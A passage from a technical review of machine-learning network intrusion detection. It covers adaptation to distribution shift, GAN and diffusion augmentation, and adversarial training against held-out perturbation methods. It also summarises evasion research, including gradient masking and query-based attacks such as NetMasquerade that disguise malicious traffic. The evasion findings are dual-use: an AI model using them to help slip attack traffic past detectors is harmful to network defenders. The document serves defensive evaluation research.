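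Mateen classifies the next batch with the single model that has the highest F1 on the labelled sample, rather than having the models vote. When the ensemble grows too large, Mateen merges models with similar scores by averaging their weights and drops the weakest.

Alotaibi and Maffeis tested light shift on CIC-IDS2017 by training on the first two days and testing on the other three. For extreme shift, they trained on one of the recordings published with the Kitsune detector and tested on the others. Each recording has its own environment and attack, so this test resembles a series of moves between networks more than gradual change. OWAD, the strongest earlier method in the table, updates a single autoencoder.

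| Method | CIC-IDS2017, F1 | CIC-IDS2017, macro-F1 | Kitsune, F1 | Kitsune, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 88.1 | 80.5 | 24.5 | 27.7 |
| OWAD | 85.1 | 71.6 | 91.3 | 67.2 |
| Mateen | 92.2 | 88.5 | 97.1 | 91.6 |

F1 rose by 4.1 points under light shift and 72.6 points under extreme shift. Alotaibi (2026) also highlights these gains in *Mitigating Distribution Shift and Label Noise*. Macro-F1 is a better guide because, as Alotaibi and Maffeis note, a method can get a high F1 by favouring benign traffic. On the Kitsune recordings, Mateen leads OWAD by 24 points in macro-F1, compared with 6 in F1.

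An ablation test shows when several models are necessary. On CIC-IDS2017, the long-lived autoencoder alone reached an F1 of 92.7, slightly above the full system, so under light shift an operator could keep one model and retrain it regularly. On a version of the Kitsune data with attacks spread evenly over the batches, the full system scored 95.9. The autoencoder alone scored 24.0, no better than a model without updates, because the few hundred new flows had little influence among hundreds of thousands of old ones.

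Mateen's drawback is the labelling it requires. On the first section's example network, a million flows a day would fill 20 batches, and analysts would have to label up to 10,000 flows a day if every batch showed a shift. Mateen can work with far fewer labels, though. When each update took as long as ten batches to arrive, analysts labelled only 750 flows in the whole CIC-IDS2017 test, about 0.05%, and Mateen's AUROC still stayed above those of OWAD and the model without updates. It also stayed above both on that dataset when half of the labels were wrong.

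Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, aim to avoid needing costly manual labels or clean benign data. On three long-term datasets, they report F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than those of methods that rely on manual labels.

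## Adding synthetic traffic from generative models

Adversarial training and ensembles can only use the attacks in the training data, and some attacks are rare in it. Researchers therefore train a generative model on the few real examples of these attacks and add the flow records it produces to the training set.

### A class with 29 examples

In *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, Basuki and Kurniasih (2026) grouped the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 into seven classes and randomly assigned 80% of the flows to the training set. They kept only 200,000 of the benign training flows, but the classes still differed enormously in size.

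| Class | Training flows |
|---|---|
| Denial of service | 201,378 |
| Benign | 200,000 |
| Port scanning | 127,043 |
| Distributed denial of service | 102,420 |
| Password guessing | 11,066 |
| Web attack | 1,744 |
| Botnet | 1,565 |
| Infiltration | 29 |

Only 29 of the training flows (0.0045%) are infiltration, so misclassifying all of them barely raises a model's average loss. This study uses batches of 256 flows, so about one batch in 87 contains an infiltration flow.

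The simplest remedy is class weighting, which multiplies each flow's loss by a factor that is larger for rarer classes. A common choice is N / (K × n), where N is the number of training flows, K the number of classes and n the size of the flow's own class. Here an infiltration flow would get a weight of about 2,781 and a benign flow 0.40, which gives every class the same total weight. But weighting adds no new examples, so a large network may memorise the 29 infiltration flows.

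### How each method makes a new flow

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, takes a rare flow x₁ and a similar flow x₂ from the same class, and places a new flow at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = x₁ + u · (x₂ − x₁), with u between 0 and 1.

The first section's SSH flow had 22 packets in 2 seconds, or 11 per second. Suppose another real flow is similar but has 26 packets in 4 seconds, or 6.5 per second. SMOTE produces a flow halfway between them, with 24 packets, a duration of 3 seconds and a rate of 8.75 packets per second. These values are inconsistent, because 24 packets in 3 seconds is 8 per second.

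ADASYN, a variant of SMOTE, generates more synthetic samples from the rare flows that lie close to other classes. *A transformer-BiGRU-based framework with data augmentation and confident learning* (2025) uses ADASYN instead of SMOTE for this reason.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can also make records from scratch, instead of altering real attacks as in Soltani and colleagues' test. A generator G turns random numbers z into a flow record, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a record is real. They train against each other on the objective

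min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The discriminator raises this value by assigning high probabilities to real records x and low ones to generated records. The generator lowers it by producing records that the discriminator classifies as real. If the generator matched the real data perfectly, the best discriminator would assign every record a probability of 0.5. Generators often produce only a few kinds of record that the discriminator classifies as real, a failure called mode collapse, and thousands of their samples may then add little variety. Wasserstein GANs replace the probability with an unrestricted score, which usually makes training more stable.

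A variational autoencoder compresses each record into a short code, as an ordinary autoencoder does, but its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code. The decoder reconstructs the record from a code drawn at random using those means and spreads. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so the trained decoder can turn random draws from that distribution into new records.

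A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program mixes a real record x₀ with random noise:

x_t = √ā_t · x₀ + √(1 − ā_t) · noise

Here ā_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t increases. A network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise. To make a new flow, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. In *Diffusion-Driven Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Enhanced DoS/DDoS Attack Classification*, Aravind, Teja and colleagues (2026) added noise over 500 steps, with the variance per step rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. After the last of these steps, about 8% of each original value remains.

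### Three uses that need different tests

Papers often present synthetic traffic as a single remedy for several problems. Balancing gives a rare class more influence by adding typical examples of it. Boundary sampling adds ambiguous records near the classifier's decision boundary to make the detector harder to evade. Some researchers also hope that synthetic attacks will prepare a detector for attack families missing from the training data.

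Each of these uses needs its own evidence, according to *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of GAN defences since extended to June 2026. To support a claim about balancing, researchers should keep the detector unchanged, compare the GAN with conventional remedies, and test on real flows that were not used to train the detector or the generator. A claim about hardening needs a defined attacker, a perturbation budget, and results on clean traffic too. A claim about new attacks needs a test on a withheld attack family or a later period, which a random split cannot provide.

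Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues reviewed 231 experiments. Of these, 90% compared their method with something else, but only 13% removed components to find out what the GAN itself contributed, and only 7% reported repeated runs. The reviewers also examined 150 pairs of results that shared a dataset and a metric. They did not calculate an average effect because no pair had matching data splits and preprocessing.

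### A GAN that seeks the boundary

Basuki and Kurniasih used a boundary-seeking GAN for both balancing and boundary sampling. It weights each generated sample by D(x) / (1 − D(x)), where D(x) is the discriminator's output. They describe this weighting as favouring ambiguous samples, with D(x) near 0.5. They trained a separate GAN for each of the three rarest classes and raised each class to 6,000 training flows. The classifier was TabTransformer, a transformer designed for tables.

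Each GAN was trained on a single attack class, so its discriminator learned to separate real flows of that class from generated ones and was given no benign traffic. The discriminator's boundary is therefore probably not the one that matters for detection. The weight also favours samples that look real instead of peaking at D(x) = 0.5, since it is 1 there and 9 at D(x) = 0.9.

The next table gives F1 on the real test flows. In the "mixed" version, Basuki and Kurniasih replaced the GAN's infiltration samples with noisy copies of real ones, because 29 flows were too few to train the generator.

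| Class | Test flows | No synthetic flows | GAN for all three | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web attack | about 436 | 0.293 | 0.611 | 0.502 |
| Botnet | 391 | 0.521 | 0.590 | 0.579 |
| Infiltration | 7 | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Macro-F1 over all eight classes rose from 82.96% to 86.50%, and the whole gain came from web attacks. The infiltration result is based on seven flows, and its apparent decline comes from two extra false labels.

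Web attacks received the same treatment in both augmented versions, yet their F1 differed by 0.11. Results may therefore vary widely between training runs, and the study reports no repeated runs. The improvement of 0.32 is larger than this difference, but the augmented model is still wrong about more than half of the flows it labels as web attacks.

Results on this class are also weak evidence of progress. The class is the same size as in the original CIC-IDS2017 release, where Engelen and colleagues found that most web-attack flows contained no attack. The generator therefore mostly learned to imitate flows with doubtful labels, and reproducing those labels raised the classifier's test score.

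### Two robustness measures

Basuki and Kurniasih's performance drop rate is the relative fall in F1 when GAN samples replace a class's real test flows. Without synthetic training data, all five models they tested had a drop rate of 100% on all three rare classes, meaning an F1 of zero. After training on the GAN's samples, no model scored lower on generated flows than on real ones, and most scored higher.

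Basuki and Kurniasih interpret this as a large gain in robustness, but the same generator produced both the training and test samples, so the augmented models had already trained on samples like those in the test. In the mixed version, TabTransformer trained on noisy copies instead of the GAN's infiltration flows, and its drop rate for infiltration stayed at 100%. The measure seems to reflect whether a model has trained on this particular generator's output.

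The random forest recognised none of the generated flows, although its macro-F1 of 96.08% on real flows implies an average F1 of at least 89% on the three rare classes. If the GAN's botnet flows resembled real ones, the forest should have caught many of them. Its failure is therefore better evidence that the samples are unrealistic than that the forest is fragile. Basuki and Kurniasih recommend repeating the test with an independent generator or a standard attack such as PGD.

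Their other measure, the false triggered rate, is closer to environmental change. It is the share of benign flows that the model first classifies correctly but labels as attacks after random noise is added. The table shows this rate for the largest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.10 on the scaled features.

| Model | Macro-F1, real data only | Macro-F1, with GAN | False triggers, real data only | False triggers, with GAN |
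|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 82.96% | 86.50% | 2.39% | 2.92% |
| Random forest | 96.08% | 96.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Decision tree | 95.91% | 95.79% | 11.13% | 49.09% |
| Shallow neural network | 75.23% | 75.25% | 38.35% | 31.03% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 72.70% | 73.40% | 4.34% | 4.41% |

Adding synthetic flows made only the shallow network clearly more stable, and it still mislabelled nearly a third of the noisy benign flows. The decision tree became far worse. TabTransformer's false-positive rate rose from 2.39% to 2.92%, which would mean about 5,000 more false alerts a day on the example network in the first section.

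### Diffusion on denial-of-service traffic

Aravind and colleagues used six classes from CIC-IDS2017: benign traffic, distributed denial of service, and four denial-of-service tools. They trained a separate diffusion model for each of the three smallest classes and generated 30,000 flows from each. A neural-network classifier with four hidden layers reached a macro-F1 of 0.86 without synthetic flows, 0.89 with SMOTE and 0.989 with diffusion.

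| Class (real flows) | Measure | No synthetic flows | SMOTE | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenEye (10,293) | Precision | 0.298 | 0.641 | 0.986 |
| | Recall | 0.979 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| Slowloris (5,796) | Precision | 0.883 | 0.806 | 0.992 |
| | Recall | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| SlowHTTPTest (5,499) | Precision | 0.876 | 0.638 | 0.990 |
| | Recall | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.993 |

According to the recall figures from Aravind and colleagues, the model without augmentation missed at most 4% of the rare attacks, although they write that it mistook many of them for benign traffic. Its main weakness was precision, especially for GoldenEye. The published scores imply about 4,750 false GoldenEye labels in the test set and about 4,790 missed flows from Hulk, the largest denial-of-service class. These counts nearly match, so the model was probably labelling Hulk flows as GoldenEye. Both tools flood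 the same web server, and an operator would have received an alert either way.

Leakage may also have affected the diffusion result. The class sizes that Aravind and colleagues list before augmentation add up to all 917,106 flows in the dataset, and they describe holding out 20% for testing with the other two methods but not with diffusion. If the diffusion models were trained on every real flow, the synthetic training data contain information about the test flows.

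The accuracy figures also suggest that diffusion was evaluated on a different test set. Weighting each class's recall by its share of the real data reproduces the published accuracy of the other two methods to within 0.1 percentage points. For diffusion, the same calculation gives 98.6%, but the published figure is 98.9%. This comparison therefore does not meet the review's standard and cannot show that diffusion is better than SMOTE.

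It also does not address very rare attacks. Each diffusion model had more than 5,000 real flows to learn from, whereas Basuki and Kurniasih's infiltration class had 29.

### Synthetic flows against class weights

Part of any gain from balancing has nothing to do with the quality of the samples. A classifier combines the evidence in a flow with how common each class was in training:

odds of infiltration = evidence from the flow × ratio of class sizes in training

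Adding synthetic flows to raise the infiltration class from 29 to 6,000 multiplies its size relative to the other classes by about 207, so the classifier can label a flow as infiltration on 207 times less evidence. Giving the class a weight of 207 has the same effect, so generating synthetic flows is worthwhile only if they achieve more than the weight does.

Basuki and Kurniasih did not try class weights on TabTransformer, but they did use them for the random forest and the decision tree. Without any synthetic flows, both tree models scored about nine points higher than the augmented TabTransformer. Since these are different models, the gap does not show that weights would have helped TabTransformer as much. But the GAN added almost nothing to either tree model's score, and the two other neural networks, which had no class weights, gained less than a point from it.

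Comparisons with SMOTE are more favourable to GANs. Basuki and Kurniasih cite work by Li, Zong and colleagues in which a GAN that aligns the features of real and synthetic flows reached a macro-F1 of 88.0% on CIC-IDS2017, against 85.9% for SMOTE. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the GAN reached 84.6% and SMOTE 75.9%.

*Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader test of six existing generators on seven security tasks, such as classifying malware and detecting hijacked internet routes. None of the tasks used the standard flow benchmarks. A GAN, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model each improved the classifier on two to four of the tasks. Five of the six generators failed to train or to produce data on at least one task.

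Kanchi and colleagues also built Nimai, a variational autoencoder that generates new samples close to a chosen real one. It improved route-hijacking detection by up to 32.6% with fewer than 200 training samples, so generated data can sometimes help even when a class is small. In a separate test on malware whose characteristics had changed over time, Nimai improved the classifier by up to 60.4% after analysts labelled 64 new samples. That is far less labelling than retraining usually needs, but someone still has to find and label the new attacks first.

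Most generators, including Nimai, failed on three tasks with wrong labels, overlapping classes or mostly empty feature tables. The web attack data in CIC-IDS2017 has wrong labels, and Basuki and Kurniasih suspect it has overlapping classes too.

### What a generator can know about an unseen attack

A generator samples from the distribution of its training data. If it is trained on floods and port scans, it can produce floods and scans with intermediate speeds and sizes, but it has no information about attacks that behave differently.

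Suppose benign flows last between 1 and 5 seconds and the known attacks last less than 0.1 seconds. A classifier might learn to flag anything shorter than 0.5 seconds. A generator trained on these attacks will add thousands of very short flows, and the rule will stay much the same. An attack that holds connections open for a minute will still pass as benign.

Synthetic attacks could still help, because a detector with a tight description of benign traffic doesn't need to know what a new attack looks like. If the synthetic attacks spread more widely than the real ones, they could push the classifier's boundary closer to the benign flows on several sides, making a new attack more likely to fall outside it. In the example, this would work only if some synthetic flows lasted longer than 5 seconds, and a generator that imitates its data well is unlikely to produce them.

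Mu, Shi and Dogan report the most relevant experiment in *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026). They trained a Wasserstein GAN on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, used its output to train five kinds of detector, and tested the detectors on attack types left out of training. On average across the datasets, AUROC for the unseen attacks rose by 3.9%, and recall at a 5% false-positive rate rose by 4.8%.

Because the false-positive rate was fixed, the detectors did not gain recall merely by raising more alerts. This gives the reply some support, but only if Mu and colleagues also kept each withheld attack out of the generator's training data. Otherwise, the synthetic flows would contain information about that attack. An average can also combine a large gain on a withheld attack that resembles the known ones, such as another flooding tool, with no gain on an attack that behaves differently.

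Mu and colleagues train their GAN with a penalty on synthetic flows that an autoencoder trained on real data reconstructs poorly. This keeps the samples close to real traffic, so wide coverage is unlikely to explain the gain. Filling gaps between known attacks or rebalancing the classes would explain a gain of this size at least as well.

A control experiment could replace the synthetic attacks with an equal number of random records scattered around the benign traffic and labelled as attacks. If recall on the withheld family rose just as much, the benefit would come from a tighter boundary around benign traffic, not from what the generator learned about attacks. Researchers would also have to measure false alarms on another day or network, because a tighter boundary is more likely to flag benign traffic that has changed. This may be why the decision tree's false triggers rose from 11% to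 49%.

### Flows that break the rules of the network

Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* that synthetic traffic may closely resemble real data without behaving realistically on a network. Sivaroopan, Silva and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comprehensive Survey on Network Traffic Synthesis* that over 80% of work on synthetic traffic does not consider whether the output follows protocol standards.

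Impossible values in synthetic flows can not only waste training time but also teach a classifier rules that never apply to real flows. After augmentation, synthetic flows made up 99.5% of Basuki and Kurniasih's infiltration class. If those flows had fractional packet counts, a classifier could fit nearly the whole class by learning that a fractional count means infiltration.

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*, checked generated traffic against explicit rules. They wrote 72 rules for one dataset of NetFlow records that contains attacks. For example, a flow that doesn't use TCP cannot have TCP flags, and a UDP flow must contain at least 8 bytes per packet, the size of a UDP header.

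Each generator produced 10,000 samples for each of four datasets. The generators included GANs, variational autoencoders, a diffusion model and transformers. More than half of the rules were each violated by several samples. Generators designed for network traffic followed the rules no better than general-purpose generators for tabular data.

Their own system, NetNomos, learns rules from real traffic and enforces them while a small language model writes each record. If the model has written "UDP" and 10 packets, a solver blocks any digits that would make the byte count less than 80. NetNomos broke no rules on three of the four datasets, although enforcement made generation about five times slower. Hè and colleagues compared its output with real traffic statistically but did not train intrusion detectors on it, so the effect on detection is unknown.

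*NetSSM* (2025) generates whole packet sequences instead of flow records, and its evaluation checks both whether the traffic complies with protocols and whether it copies the training data. In *A Tale of Two Methods* (2024), Schoen, Blanc and colleagues found that Bayesian networks, simpler models of how each feature depends on a few others, produced more realistic and useful benign traffic than GANs did and needed less computation. The study did not generate attack traffic.

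A synthetic record may obey every rule and still not describe an attack. Without the connection's content, nobody can confirm by inspection that a synthetic infiltration flow would have compromised a machine.

Running the attack, instead of generating its traffic with a model, keeps the packet counts, sizes and rates consistent with each other because real programs exchange the packets. *ConCap* (2025) is a tool that does this in a small isolated network and labels the traffic automatically. Researchers can also use it to record a newly published attack, for which a generator would have no examples. But the shortcuts found in CIC-IDS2017 also came from staged attacks, so researchers would need to vary the machines, timing and tools between runs.

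## Defences tested against perturbation methods they were not trained on

A classifier trained on synthetic flows can learn to recognise little more than the generator's mistakes. Similarly, a detector that undergoes adversarial training may learn the patterns that one perturbation method leaves in flow records, then fail when the attacker uses a different method.

### The marks a method leaves

Flow records often include a count of packets with TCP's urgent flag set, and this count is zero in nearly all traffic. If zero stays zero after scaling, FGSM at ε = 0.1 changes the count to 0.1 or −0.1, values that real traffic may never produce. If every perturbed flow in the training data is an attack, the detector can catch them all by flagging those values.

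Adding perturbed benign flows doesn't remove the shortcut. FGSM pushes each flow towards the opposite label, so it tends to move the column in one direction for attack flows and the other for benign flows. The sign of the change then reveals the correct label. Researchers call this label leaking, and a detector affected by it typically scores higher on perturbed flows than on clean ones.

JSMA alters only a few features and may leave the urgent count at zero, so a detector that relies on unusual values to spot attacks would miss one made with JSMA.

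### A ladder of tests

These tests run from the easiest for a defence to the hardest.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, same budget | The training had its intended effect | The detector may only recognise the method's marks |
| Same method, larger budget | The defence does not depend on one size of change | The marks are still there, only larger |
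| Held-out method | Some protection carries over to other changes | The new method may closely resemble the training methods |
| Query attack on the defended model | Trial and error finds no easy way past the detector | A more efficient search, or an attacker who knows the defence |
| Adaptive attack | An attacker who knew the defence and targeted it still failed | A better adaptive attack |

A bad result is more conclusive than a good one, because a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor.

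The model that the perturbations target also matters. Alatawi ran the query-based methods ZOO and HopSkipJump against a substitute model and transferred the resulting perturbations to the defended models, so neither method queried those models directly.

All five tests use familiar attack families. The next section covers families absent from training.

### Two early tests with methods held out

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Def-IDS*, trained a small neural network on clean flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, synthetic flows from a GAN, and flows perturbed with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and JSMA. The full system classified 97.4% to 98.3% of perturbed test flows correctly. Wang and colleagues also present it as a defence against unknown attacks, but these scores come from the easiest kind of test, because the system had trained on all four perturbation methods.

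In a separate experiment that did leave methods out of training, the researchers retrained the detector on one method at a time, without the GAN, and tested it on all four. The table gives its accuracy.

| Perturbed flows in training | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 32.8% |
| FGSM | 92.4% | 84.6% | 74.1% | 86.7% |
| BIM | 74.2% | 93.1% | 85.3% | 77.3% |
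| DeepFool | 62.4% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 69.2% |
| JSMA | 74.5% | 81.2% | 74.3% | 91.4% |

The defended detector's accuracy averaged about 92% on the perturbation method used in training and 77% on the others, compared with 40% for the undefended detector. About 70% of the gain carried over to methods not used in training.

The detector's accuracy was 93.1% against FGSM, which it was trained on, but 74.2% against BIM, even though both methods had the same budget. A detector that resisted every change of that size would do about as well against both, so the gap suggests that this one learned some patterns specific to FGSM.

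A detector trained on clean and GAN-generated flows had seen none of the four perturbation methods, so its results are also held-out. It reached 59.7% to 71.3%, better than an undefended detector but mostly worse than one trained on a different perturbation method. All these tests used transfer attacks, with only 500 perturbed flows per method.

Haroon and Ali (2023), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained an ensemble on perturbations from JSMA, PGD and the momentum iterative method, which repeats FGSM and carries over part of each previous step. They held out FGSM for testing. The ensemble combined a decision tree, a random forest, k-nearest neighbours and logistic regression, with no neural network. They computed the perturbations on a multilayer perceptron and transferred them to the ensemble.

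| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Undefended, FGSM | Defended, clean | Defended, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 80.0% | 65.0% | 93.0% | 98.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 73.0% | 52.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.8% | 82.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Haroon and Ali report no scores on the three methods used in training, so readers can't tell how much protection the ensemble lost on FGSM, the unseen method. FGSM is also closely related to two of the training methods, which makes this a mild test.

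The NSL-KDD results look too good. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 13 points, and the defended ensemble did better on perturbed flows than on clean ones. Label leaking could explain the second result. Data leakage could explain both, because Haroon and Ali seem to have made the perturbed training flows from the test set. If so, the ensemble trained on near-copies of its test flows, with the correct labels.

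On UNSW-NB15, accuracy under FGSM rose from 52% to 78%, but F1 rose only from 0.21 to 0.35. The defended ensemble probably still misclassified many of the rarer attacks.

Haroon and Ali also summarise a 2019 study by Martins and colleagues of denial-of-service traffic. Without a defence, perturbations lowered AUROC by 13% on NSL-KDD and 40% on CIC-IDS2017. When the detectors were trained on three perturbation methods and tested on a fourth, AUROC fell by 4% on NSL-KDD and 18% on CIC-IDS2017.

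### Newer tests that separate seen from unseen

Olukola and Rahimi trained one of the ensembles they compared with AMDS on PGD alone. The earlier averages for this ensemble combined its results on PGD with its results on methods it was not trained on, and the table lists these separately. SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs for small random changes to the input.

| Perturbation method | Plain voting | PGD-trained ensemble |
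|---|---|---|
| PGD, as in training | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| PGD, with a limit on the total change | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| FGSM | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| SPSA | 95.7% | 91.4% |

Adversarial training gained 0.6 points on the perturbation method used in training and lost about 0.9 points on average across the other four. The perturbations did little damage to plain voting, so the training had little to repair. High accuracy on an unseen method is evidence of a working defence only if the undefended model does worse.

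Soltani and colleagues report that they tested models trained on one perturbation method against perturbations from the other. However, their main results give one score per method, and they do not state which method the model was trained on.

SAGE, which chooses a defence for each flow, failed almost completely against DeepFool on one dataset when it was trained without that method. This result and the Def-IDS table suggest that protection can carry over well between similar perturbation methods but hardly at all to a different one.

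### Gradient masking

A defence can also pass a test because it stops the attack algorithm from working. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes gradient masking, in which a defence has no useful gradients for computing perturbations. The model may be as easy to fool as before, but FGSM and PGD can't find the perturbations that would fool it.

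The earlier linear detector, with 42 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, shows how this happens. If its designer adds a step that rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1, a tiny change to a feature usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM then changes nothing, and the detector appears perfectly robust. But an attacker can compute the changes on a copy without the rounding step. Moving each feature by 0.2 also moves its rounded value by 0.2, so the attack flow's score still falls from 0.6 to −0.24.

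Rounding is one of several causes of gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) also lists numerical errors, randomness in the model, and gradients too small or too large to use. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that some networks seem to learn masking without any design feature that causes it.

Researchers look for warning signs. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), a study of image classifiers, uses three checks:

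- Attacks with full access to the model should do more damage than transferred ones.
- Repeated steps should do more damage than a single step.
- Accuracy should approach zero when the budget is large enough.

Nasir and colleagues' LARAR fails the second check, although their weak PGD settings are a likelier cause than masked gradients.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to the common practice of treating five signs of gradient obfuscation as a conclusive test.

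Gradient masking matters for intrusion detection because many defences include decision trees, hard votes or rounding, which give an attacker no useful gradient. Query attacks test these systems better because they don't need gradients.

### Adaptive attacks on combined defences

Several weak defences may not add up to a strong one, though designers often hope they will. If a detector adds an anomaly check to a classifier, for example, an adaptive attacker looks for one change that lowers both the classifier's attack score and the anomaly score. The second check therefore helps only if such changes are rare.

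The main evidence on this point is several years old and comes from image classifiers. He et al. (2017) found that an attacker who knew a combination of weak defences could defeat it with small changes to the input. Athalye et al. examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking built into the design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Tramèr et al. (2020) broke thirteen more, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

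AMDS is one of the few combined defences for network traffic whose designers tested it with adaptive attacks, but neither of their two attacks lowered its suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the changes needed to lower the score's three components conflict, but a simpler explanation is that the attacks' search for suitable changes didn't work.

The attacks may also have been aimed at the wrong part of the defence. In testing, 76.5% of flows skipped the suspicion score because the ensemble was more than 85% confident and its members largely agreed. An attacker who knew the design could try to make the members agree on the wrong label and so avoid the suspicion score.

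### Attacks that learn from a detector's reactions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, tested detectors with a much stronger query attack. Their program, NetMasquerade, changes packet timing and adds dummy packets so that attack traffic resembles benign traffic. Its only feedback is whether the detector blocks each trial flow.

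They tested it on 12 kinds of attack against six detectors, including Kitsune, a recurrent network, and a multilayer perceptron using CICFlowMeter features. On average, 96.7% of the disguised flows evaded detection, ranging from 91.8% against Kitsune to 98.8% against a system that analyses traffic frequencies. Randomly changing the timing of the same number of packets let only 11% to 22% of flows past each detector. This gap fits the earlier comparison of aligned and random changes.

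Liu and colleagues then protected two of the detectors with BARS, a certified defence, which guarantees that no change smaller than a calculated distance in feature space can alter the model's label. NetMasquerade's success rate stayed high on all eight test datasets, and on some it was higher than without BARS. Inserting a few packets moved the features further than the calculated distance, so the attacks succeeded without violating the guarantee.

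Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training would fail for the same reason, but they show the failure only for BARS. They suggest training on altered packets instead of altered feature values.

In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) use "adaptive" to mean that their attack adapts its choice of features. They attacked a single undefended random forest, so the study is not an adaptive test of a defence. They made small random changes to traffic and recorded the detector's response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. They then used statistical tests to identify the features that seemed to cause the reactions: duration, total packets, and the packet and byte rates.

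Changing those features cut the forest's accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 99.25% to 48% and its recall from 97% to 44%. If the test had equal numbers of attack and benign flows, the published scores imply that the forest also flagged about 48% of benign flows. In that case, the study must have altered benign traffic too. An attacker has little reason to do that, so recall measures evasion better than accuracy does.

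Ennaji and colleagues call the setting strictly black-box, but an outsider can't normally read a detector's processor load or memory use. The attack also adds a fixed amount to each chosen feature, without recalculating the packet rate from the packet count and duration.

### Fewer queries, tighter constraints

Real attackers may have far less freedom than these tests assume. Ennaji and colleagues themselves argue that attackers rarely know a detector's internals and that repeated queries are easy to notice.

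The reply is strongest for a passive NIDS, which gives the attacker no feedback, and weaker for a detector that blocks traffic, which is the kind Liu and colleagues assume. Against one such detector, NetMasquerade reached 36% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. HopSkipJump needs a new search for each flow it disguises, whereas NetMasquerade needs only an initial set of probes and then reuses what it has learned.

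The example network in the first section already produces about 10,000 false alerts a day, so 1,000 probes would increase alerts by at most a tenth. Analysts might still notice that the probes came from the same few machines.

Defenders can also monitor for suspiciously similar queries. However, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack on images whose queries varied enough that one such monitor, Blacklight, detected none of its attempts.

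A defence can also mislead the attacker. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* proposes small changes to traffic features that corrupt the signals an attacker observes. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such a defence would have to corrupt many of these signals to work. When 5% of the feedback was wrong, the NetMasquerade attack's success rate fell by only about six points, and at 30% it declined but did not collapse.

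Tighter constraints make evasion harder, but NetMasquerade works with real packets and makes at most ten modifications per flow. Liu and colleagues checked that two kinds of flood attack kept nearly the same bandwidth, although they give less evidence that the other attacks still worked.

The reply therefore lowers the estimate of how often attackers succeed, especially against passive detectors. It gives much weaker support to a defence that fails on a held-out method, because a transfer attack needs no queries.

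### The hardest test each defence has faced

| Defence | Hardest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, full system | Methods used in training | 97–98% accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues, trained on one method | Held-out methods | 62–87% accuracy |
| Haroon and Ali | Held-out FGSM, similar to two training methods | 78–99.9% accuracy, possibly inflated by leakage |
| SAGE | Held-out methods | Near-total failure on DeepFool on one dataset |
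| PGD-trained ensemble, tested by Olukola and Rahimi | Held-out methods | No better overall than plain voting |
| BARS, tested by Liu and colleagues | Query attack on the defended model | Most attacks still succeeded |
| AMDS, by Olukola and Rahimi | Adaptive attack, probably too weak | 4.2% attack success |

No defence in the table has withstood a strong adaptive attack, meaning one designed around that particular defence. Alatawi's adversarially trained ensemble and SHIELD-IDS have not been tested against any adaptive attack. González-Ramos and colleagues went further than most by using AutoAttack, but its attacks are standard ones.

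## Detecting attack families absent from training

A detector that passes every test in the previous section may still miss a kind of attack that was not in its training data.

### A wide margin around the known attacks

For example, an attacker can lower a flow's score in the earlier linear detector by at most 0.84. If port scans all score about 3, they still score above 2 after perturbation and raise an alert. But a brief connection from an infected machine to its botnet's controller might score −2, like the web browsing it resembles. The detector would then miss it, however far port scans score above the alert threshold.

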